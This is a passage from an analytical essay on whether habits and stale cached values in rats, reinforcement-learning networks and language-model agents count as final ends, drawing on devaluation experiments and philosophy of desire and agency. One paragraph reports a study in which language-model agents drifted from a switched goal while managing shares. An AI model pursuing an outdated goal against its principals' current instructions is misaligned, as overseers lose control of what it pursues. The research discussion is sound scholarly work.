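With its weights fixed, the network could adapt only through its internal activity, which carried information about recent actions and rewards. Training had given it a second way of learning, different from the one used to train it and far faster. In another task, the network adjusted its choices at a rate thousands of times higher than the learning rate for its weights.

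The two-step task alone cannot show that the network was planning. An agent could work out from recent rewards whether S1 or S2 is currently better, then use a stored preference for A1 or A2 that matches. Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this produces the same pattern as planning, without looking ahead.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. The network moved among 32 situations whose connections never changed. One situation gave a reward of 5, ten gave 1 and the other 21 gave -1, and these rewards were randomly rearranged for each episode. The network received the arrangement as part of its input and had five steps to process it before making five moves. It did almost as well as possible on arrangements that were not in its training, and better than an agent that used a successor representation. There are over a billion arrangements, so it could not have stored an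 answer for each. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the two-step result.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent with two policies, one simpler than the other. With some settings, the fuller policy showed the model-based pattern in the two-step task, while the simpler one showed the model-free pattern. Disabling the network behind the fuller policy shifted the agent's behaviour away from the model-based pattern, much as damage to the goal-directed network does in rats.

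To find out how a trained agent chooses, one has to test it, because knowing whether its developers used a model-free method or gave it a model does not settle the question.

### When the weights no longer change

Many neural networks stop learning from reward once training ends, as Wang's network did when the researchers fixed its weights. This affects what counts as a fair devaluation test. The network's choice depends on its weights w and its current input x:

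action = π(x, w)

Reward enters through the training rule,

w ← w + αg

where g is an adjustment calculated from the reward and α is the learning rate. After training, the developers stop applying this rule. If they then change the reward function, the formula that assigns rewards, neither w nor x changes, so the network acts exactly as before.

Suppose developers reward a robot for collecting cans, fix its weights, and then set the reward for cans to zero in their own files. Because the robot receives no information about this change, it keeps collecting cans. It would do this whether it planned perfectly, used cached values, or merely moved in response to seeing a can, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

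A fair test must let the agent observe the devaluation. If reward is part of the input, as it was for Wang's network, the agent can experience the lower reward directly. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a forerunner of that work, reports that the network performed no better than chance when its input omitted the reward. Experimenters can also describe the change in the input, as Wang and colleagues did with the 32 situations, or resume training only near the outcome, as in the LoCA test. Resumed training tests both the learning method and the network, so either could cause a failure.

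Observing the change may not be enough if the agent never had to use such information in training. Wang's network trained on rewards that kept changing, so it got more reward by responding to the changes. If cans were always worth the same during training, the robot had no chance to learn what a lower reward for cans means, and it might keep collecting them even after observing the change.

Experimenters could check whether the robot has registered the change by putting a can in front of it, just as they offer rats the sugar again to see whether the rats refuse it. If the robot still picks up the can, it has probably not registered the change. If it leaves the can alone but still drives across the building to the room where the cans are, it resembles the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less.

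### Language models

A language-model agent chooses actions using a model that produces text by predicting what comes next. Experimenters can tell the agent in writing that an outcome has lost its value, much as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues told their students that gold would now cost them money.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented the two-step task as text to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, for 20 rounds at a time. The paper concluded that GPT-3 relied on a model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) included the same task in a set of psychological tests for language models, with 100 simulated runs by default.

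The GPT-3 result is old, and the objection from Akam and colleagues also applies to it. GPT-3's training text may have included descriptions of the task, since psychologists had been publishing on it since 2011. The two-step task measures how an agent responds to wins and losses over a few rounds, and it does not devalue an outcome that the agent has long been working for.

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no outcome-devaluation test on a language-model agent. This is weak evidence that nobody has run one, because the search did not cover reward-revaluation tests, which are closely related.

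*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, comes close to a devaluation test. The agents managed a portfolio of shares. The researchers switched the agents' goal partway through and, at the end, asked them to state their goal. When only the switch pushed agents off course, those that had drifted nearly always stated a mixture of goals, such as balancing high profits with low emissions. However, an agent that has read two instructions may be trying to satisfy both, which is different from pursuing an outcome it knows to be worthless.

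*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in grid worlds. The researchers altered the grids without making them harder, and searched the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned for information about the goal. They warn that an agent that keeps failing may lack ability rather than a goal. The same could also be true of an agent that failed a devaluation test. *AgentHabit* (2026) uses "habit" in a sense closer to the everyday one, for tendencies that recur across tasks, such as how thoroughly an agent checks its work. An agent with a habit of thorough checking might drop it at once if checking stopped being useful.

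A devaluation test for a language-model agent would have to include training. Over many tasks, experimenters could reward the agent for using one tool to earn red tokens and another to earn blue ones, and then fix its weights. They would tell half the copies of the agent that red tokens had become worthless, and tell the other half that blue tokens had. Each copy would then choose between the tools without seeing any results. Each would also have to say which tool earns which token, because a copy that didn't know might keep choosing the tool for the worthless token and appear to be acting out of habit.

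## Whether a stale cached value is a final end

Suppose experimenters tell a language-model agent that red tokens have become worthless, but it keeps using the tool that earns them. It can still say correctly which tool earns which tokens, so it has not lost track of what its choices produce. It would remain unclear whether the agent now wants red tokens for their own sake. The same question arises for an overtrained rat, and more trials of the same kind would not answer it, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about what wanting requires.

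### Desire for an outcome

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defended a strict standard they had first proposed in 1990. An animal's behaviour warrants an explanation by belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from a rational combination of the two. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome (the desire criterion). An overtrained rat's pressing fails the desire criterion, so by this standard it gives no evidence of a desire.

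Many philosophers analyse human action in a similar way. As Liljeholm (2021) explains in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, they count a bodily movement as an action if a desire for some state of the world causes it, together with a belief that the movement will bring that state about. She matches the desire to the reward in psychologists' models of choice. One candidate for the belief is a measure of how much difference the action makes:

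ΔP = p(r | a) − p(r | not a)

Here p(r | a) is the probability of reward r when the animal performs action a, and p(r | not a) is the probability when it doesn't. If food arrives in 40% of the seconds in which a rat presses and 10% of those in which it doesn't, ΔP is 0.3. If free food then raises the 10% to 40%, ΔP falls to zero, and a rat that has learned this has no reason to press.

A cached value combines belief and desire in a single number, so a value of 10 could stand for a certain reward of 10 or an even chance of 20. An example from Liljeholm shows why this matters, although she uses it for another purpose. Someone who is equally hungry and thirsty can live in one of two places. In one, one action usually produces food and another usually produces water. In the other, both actions usually produce food and neither ever produces water. At first all four actions are worth the same.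 After a large meal, someone living where water is available can switch to the action that produces it. A learner that had stored only the four equal totals would not know that switching would help. This is the best argument for the strict standard, because such a learner contains nothing we could identify as a desire for food or for water.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If an animal's behaviour doesn't change as predicted, an assumption other than the hypothesis may be wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave the example of the rats that had to drink sugar solution while thirsty before thirst affected their choice of action. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the drink. But Heyes and Dickinson thought that researchers who made too much of such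 possibilities could never reject an explanation by belief and desire, even for a sunflower that turns towards the sun.

Allen and Bekoff also defended animals that persist when their behaviour prevents a reward. Wayne Hershberger's chicks kept running towards a food bowl they could reach only by moving away. They still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that running towards the bowl worked.

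Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a single pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking resumed. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, getting that food made the pigeon start pecking again. This answer is convincing for the pigeon, whose pecking depended on what the signal predicted and not on what the pecking achieved.

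The overtrained rat's pressing does not depend on a current desire for sugar, but the strict standard leaves open whether it depends on a desire for something else, such as seeing the lever move. To find out, an experimenter would have to devalue the lever's movement.

Suppose a rat has learned to push a lever left or right, earning the same amount of sugar either way. While the rat is behind a clear plastic screen, a motor moves the lever left several times, and a mild shock follows each time. If the rat had been pushing left to make the lever go left, it should now push right. If the sight of the lever merely triggers a push, the rat should push left as often as before. Fear of the lever itself would reduce both movements. A rat that switched direction would meet the desire criterion, although it no longer cared about sugar.

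### What a stale value is wrong about

Another argument against treating a stale value as a final end is that a final end cannot be stale. A cached value estimates future reward, and calling it stale means that the estimate is wrong. But if someone wants a thing for its own sake, its worth to him does not depend on what it leads to, so he cannot be wrong about it in this way. For example, inflation gives a miser a reason to reconsider if he wants coins for what they buy, but not if he wants them for their own sake.

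Sripada's view of reinforcement learners in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* supports this argument. On this view, the reward function fixes what a learner seeks for its own sake, and the learner's values are only predictions of reward. If the function rewards cheese more than grapes, the learner may choose grapes by accident or because it doesn't know which action leads to which food, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. By this reasoning, a learner that goes for grapes because grapes used to lead to cheese still has cheese as its end.

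A critic can reply that this confuses the learner's ends with those of its training. We can describe the same learner as a chooser, which takes the action with the highest stored value, and a teacher, which compares the stored values with the reward and edits them. Since the chooser never consults the reward, it wants whatever has the highest stored value, and an edit changes what it wants without showing that it was mistaken.

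Allport describes a mother who first looked after her child because she feared what her neighbours would think, but who came to love the child. If her love had faded when the neighbours turned against her, it would be odd to tell her that she had corrected an overestimate.

The arithmetic is the same whether we describe a cached value as an estimate or as a want. But the idea of an estimate better explains how the value changes during learning. Each update moves it towards the reward that actually follows, and the updates stop when the two agree. A value that changes in this way functions as an estimate, even if it also functions partly as a want.

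That evidence disappears when learning stops. Suppose the robot whose developers fixed its weights and then stopped rewarding cans has a stored value of 10 for collecting them. Nothing will correct that value, but Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers a way to call it wrong. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so, and so a heart that stops for good has failed. Butlin argues that learning can set standards too, because training keeps the connections that have good effects and modifies the others. The robot's 10 would then be a false estimate because of how training produced it.

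An appeal to history needs some limit. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people does not seem to be the leak's function.

Our own final ends can also have started as means to something else. People probably like sweetness because sweet foods gave their ancestors energy. Someone who enjoys a calorie-free sweetener may just like the taste, without being mistaken about the calories. Heyes and Dickinson say, in another context, that what matters for belief and desire is the rationality of the individual's psychological processes, not that of evolution. Those processes keep adjusting the value of pressing to fit the reward in a rat that is still learning, but they no longer do so in the robot with fixed weights, so its preference for cans looks more like our liking for sweetness.

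Examining how the robot uses its stored value doesn't settle the matter either. Okitsu and Sakai's simulated animal plans as far as a meal and adds a cached value for the situation after it. That value may be an estimate of later reward, or it may be how much the animal wants to reach that situation, whatever follows. The total is the same either way, so two planners that differed only in this respect would always make the same choice.

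The developers could copy the robot and turn learning back on in the copy. They could train away almost any preference by punishing it, so the test would be informative only if they changed nothing else and let the copy collect cans for no reward. If its value for cans then fell, that would suggest that the 10 in the original had been an estimate. But the original will never learn again, so calling its value a mistake depends on its past or on what happens to a different machine. The argument from error is much stronger for a living rat, which can still learn.

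### The reward theory of desire

Schroeder's example of the child who comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake belongs to a theory he set out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). He thinks a kind of learning is essential to desire, while motivation and pleasure are usual effects of desire. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is for it to count as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it has happened tends to produce the signal from which the brain's reward system learns.

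The theory can account for wants that nobody can act on, such as a football fan's desire for her team to have won yesterday's match. If news of a win produces the reward signal, then according to the theory she wanted the win all along. The theory also gives a more definite answer about what an animal wants than we can get from its lever presses, because the answer depends on what drives learning inside the animal.

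It is less clear how the theory applies to a cached value. In a model-free learner, the prediction error trains behaviour. This error depends on both the reward just received, r, and the cached value of the new situation. A light with a high cached value therefore raises the error and trains new actions, just as food does. If anything that raises the error counts as a reward, a rat that learns to press a new lever for the light wants the light for its own sake.

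That interpretation is too broad. A cupboard that leads to breakfast has a high cached value, so arriving at it unexpectedly raises the error too. Everyone who opened a cupboard to get breakfast would then want to reach the cupboard for its own sake, and hardly anything would be merely a means. Counting only r as reward would avoid this, but brains do not separate reward from cached value neatly. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys and found that cells that had responded to unexpected juice came to respond to the cue that predicted it. An observer could not tell from those cells alone whether the monkey had received a reward or a cue predicting one.

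How far a value fades can distinguish a stale cached value from a final end. Suppose a light has a value of 0.9 for each of two rats, and each time it appears, its value moves a tenth of the way towards the reward it brings. For one rat, all of the 0.9 came from the food that used to follow the light. For the other, 0.4 came from the food and 0.5 comes from the light itself, which has become rewarding. If the light now appears repeatedly without food, its value falls towards 0 for the first rat and towards 0.5 for the second.

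| Appearances without food | Value if it all came from food | Value if the light is also rewarding in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 50 | less than 0.01 | 0.50 |

Both values fall, so some fading does not rule out a final end. The difference is whether the value keeps falling towards zero or levels off above it. An experimenter could not learn much from ten appearances, because a value that fades slowly looks like one that is about to level off.

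Fading also doesn't show that something was never wanted for its own sake. People grow tired of music they once loved, and nobody concludes that they liked it only as a means. The light's cached value is different because it falls as a result of the food no longer coming. If the food came back in a form the rat liked, the value would recover.

Sripada describes how a thing could start to contribute to r. A boy watches American football with his father and friends. He has an inborn liking for their company and for displays of athleticism. Through a process Sripada calls attachment, the Detroit Lions become a source of reward signals in their own right. If the boy had only a cached value for the team, he would gradually lose interest if he had to watch alone and got nothing else out of it, but with an attachment he would still find a win rewarding.

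Sripada's account of the mechanism is only a first attempt, and it treats attachment as separate from the learning of values. If the two are separate, long practice with a lever does not by itself make the lever's movement a final end, however high its cached value becomes. Allport's sailor could have become attached to the sea as the boy did to the Lions, in which case his wages might have mattered less than his shipmates or the weather.

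### Reading wants from patterns of behaviour

Some philosophers and computer scientists think we can identify what an agent wants without finding a desire or a reward signal inside it. Under what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and we are entitled to keep doing so if this predicts its behaviour well. The method applies to rats, people and machines, and does not require us to know how they work.

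*Discovering Agents* builds on Dennett's idea by characterising agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that goes where the cheese is likely to be would behave differently if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to make the grass green and probably wouldn't if the grass didn't need water.

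These tests can give different results over different periods. Suppose Mr Jones has used the sprinkler every evening for years. His landlord replaces the grass with plastic, and Mr Jones keeps watering it for another week. His behaviour on any one of those evenings does not depend on whether the grass needs water, but over a month it does. Someone who watched for a week might decide that he liked running the sprinkler, while someone who watched for a month would say that he wanted green grass and was slow to change.

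A model-free rat keeps pressing in a short extinction test but would stop if pressing went on failing. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) defined agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and took up Dennett's puzzle of how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. Their definition alone does not identify the goal of a rat whose pressing responds to food over weeks but not over minutes.

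One can go further and credit a model-free learner with intentions. This conflicts with the everyday idea that someone who intends a result has planned it and knows how to cause it, but people also act intentionally when they have no time to plan. A driver who brakes for a child brakes on purpose without comparing the consequences of braking and steering.

This is a reasonable argument against making deliberation a condition of intention, but it doesn't show what a model-free rat intends. The driver knows what braking is for and could say so afterwards, while the rat's cached value contains no information about the outcome. The rat might intend to get food, to get something good or to move the lever. Bennett's argument implies that we can attribute any desire to the rat if we adjust the belief to match.

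Pattern-based views can still distinguish some cases. We can predict what the rat will do in a short extinction test just by knowing that it presses when it sees the lever, and attributing a desire to it doesn't improve the prediction. The woman who still chooses a restaurant after its chef has left is different, because she changes her plans as needed to get there. We would need a very long list of triggered movements to predict everything she does, when we could simply say that she wants to eat there. Dennett's method therefore supports attributing that desire to her. It does not show whether she wants to eat there for its own sake, because someone who wrongly expected a good dinner would do the same things.

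### Acting without a reason

A rat might also act without having desires in the full sense. Butlin describes a basic kind of agency by comparing two artificial systems. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one, and its labels didn't affect which picture came next. DQN, a 2015 program that played Atari games, learned from changes in the score. Its moves affected what it saw next, so it could learn to make a move that earned nothing immediately but led to points later.

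Butlin counts DQN as an agent but AlexNet as only a classifier, because an agent's outputs must come from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about what the outputs lead to must influence this learning, and the learning must serve to improve feedback over a whole series of interactions. Q-learning meets both conditions, although it never looks ahead. A system that learned this way remains an agent after its weights are fixed, because that learning still explains its outputs.

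If habits rest on cached values, an overtrained rat's presses are actions even after the food has been devalued, because they came from learning about what pressing led to. But this does not make pressing a final end. Butlin thinks the same learning history can give a whole system a goal by which we can judge its performance. Since pressing developed because it brought reward, pressing without reward would seem to count as a failure.

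The answer may differ if habits store no values. Butlin considers a network that learns by copying the moves of a reinforcement learner. The network may play exactly as well as the learner it copies, but he denies that it is an agent, because its own learning never responds to the results of its moves. A value-free habit resembles this network, because reward does not appear in its learning rule. By Butlin's reasoning, the rat as a whole would still be an agent, but its habitual presses might not be actions.

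Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes minimal agency from a more demanding kind. Systems that use a model to search forward through possible consequences can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. An overtrained rat's habitual pressing does not qualify, because the rat presses without searching forward. The woman's booking a table qualifies, since she does it in order to eat at the restaurant. Her choice of restaurant does not qualify in the same way, because she relies on a cached value without considering what the dinner will be like.

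Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* allows for such mixtures by treating goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons as separate dimensions of agency. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons that apply only in particular contexts. A reason is the animal's own only if the animal can make mistakes and the reason fits with its other reasons. A rat acting on a stale value can make mistakes, but the value does not combine with what the rat knows about sugar and sickness, so it does not easily meet the second condition.

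A goal chosen without forward search may still be a final end. People who want music for its own sake need not predict what it will lead to, so their choice looks like the choice of a stale goal, which also involves no check of a further outcome. The difference should appear when they do check. If the woman thinks about the missing chef and loses interest in the restaurant, she wanted a good dinner. If she knows the food will be poor and still wants to go, she wants something else that the restaurant offers, or wants to be there for its own sake.

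### Four tests for a new final end

The strict standard, the argument from error, the reward theory and the behavioural views each suggest something an experimenter can look for. The four tests below combine these ideas, but none of the sources proposes all four together.

The experimenter should first test whether the agent learns new ways to get the thing it seems to want. These must be actions that have never brought the old reward and now lead only to that thing. If the agent learns them, the thing can still train behaviour, which is what matters under the reward theory.

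The experimenter should then name the supposed goal and block the usual way to it. If the rat wants the lever down, it should try pressing it with its nose when it cannot use its paws. *Cognitive ethology past, present and speculations on the future* describes an older list of signs of purpose, which includes taking the easiest route to a goal and persisting until one reaches it. The experimenter should name the goal in advance because, as the article notes, we can look for the easiest route only if we already know the goal.

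The agent should also have experienced the outcome since it was devalued. Otherwise it may, like Dickinson with the watermelon, be pursuing the outcome because it hasn't yet learned that it no longer likes it.

Finally, the agent must keep seeking the thing while learning continues, over enough trials for an outdated estimate to disappear. To find out how many trials are enough, the experimenter can pair another cue with a food that the same animal still likes, then present that cue alone. If the animal stops seeking that cue after 200 trials but still seeks the light after 2,000, slow learning is a poor explanation for why it seeks the light. A machine with fixed weights cannot be tested this way, but a copy that is still learning can.

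The table applies these tests to four cases. "The thing" is the lever's movement for the overtrained rat, the light for the rat that works for a cue, the chosen goal for the person, and the sea for Allport's sailor.

| Case | Learns new means to the thing? | Gets round obstacles? | Keeps seeking it after contact with the devalued outcome? | Keeps seeking it while learning continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
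| Overtrained rat | The standard experiment does not test this | The standard experiment does not test this | Yes in a short extinction test, but pressing soon falls if it delivers the devalued food | No, pressing declines when nothing comes |
| Rat that works for a cue | Yes, it learns to press a new lever | Unknown | It works for the light after devaluation, but this counts only if it has tasted the food again | Unknown; a cached value should fade |
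| Person who chooses a goal by its cached value | She uses different buttons to pursue the same goal | Probably, since she plans how to reach the goal | Unknown, because the experiment devalued nothing | Unknown; the goal's value should fall with each disappointment |
| Allport's sailor | Allport mentions only his longing | Unknown | Probably, since he knows he no longer needs the wages | Unknown, because he has left the sea |

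The case for a new final end is weakest for the overtrained rat. It presses less when pressing brings nothing, as it would if a cached value were falling, and also when pressing delivers food it dislikes. A rat that wanted the lever down for its own sake might stop pressing to avoid food it disliked more than it liked the lever, but it would have no obvious reason to stop when pressing brought nothing and the lever still moved. The decline does not show whether the rat had been acting on a stale estimate or from a value-free habit.

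The rat that works for a light is a better candidate for having a final end, because the light trains a new action. But we still need to know what the rat does after a very large number of trials without food. The person who chooses by cached value is the most flexible of the four in how she reaches a goal, but this doesn't show whether she would keep the goal once its reward had gone.

An agent that passed all four tests might still have a hidden reason for what it does. Mill's miser could learn new ways to get money, overcome obstacles and go on for decades because having money pleased him, and his estimate of that pleasure would be accurate. Although the tests can rule out an outdated estimate of a reward that an experimenter has identified and removed, they can't exclude a reward that nobody has thought of. Bertocci raised this objection to Allport.

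The most useful test of the sailor's longing would be to send him back to sea, where experience could correct it. He would make several long voyages without pay, preferably in bad weather and with a crew he didn't know. If he was bored by the third voyage, his longing had probably depended on a false expectation. If he signed on for a tenth, it would be reasonable to look for something he enjoyed on board before concluding that he wanted the sea for its own sake.
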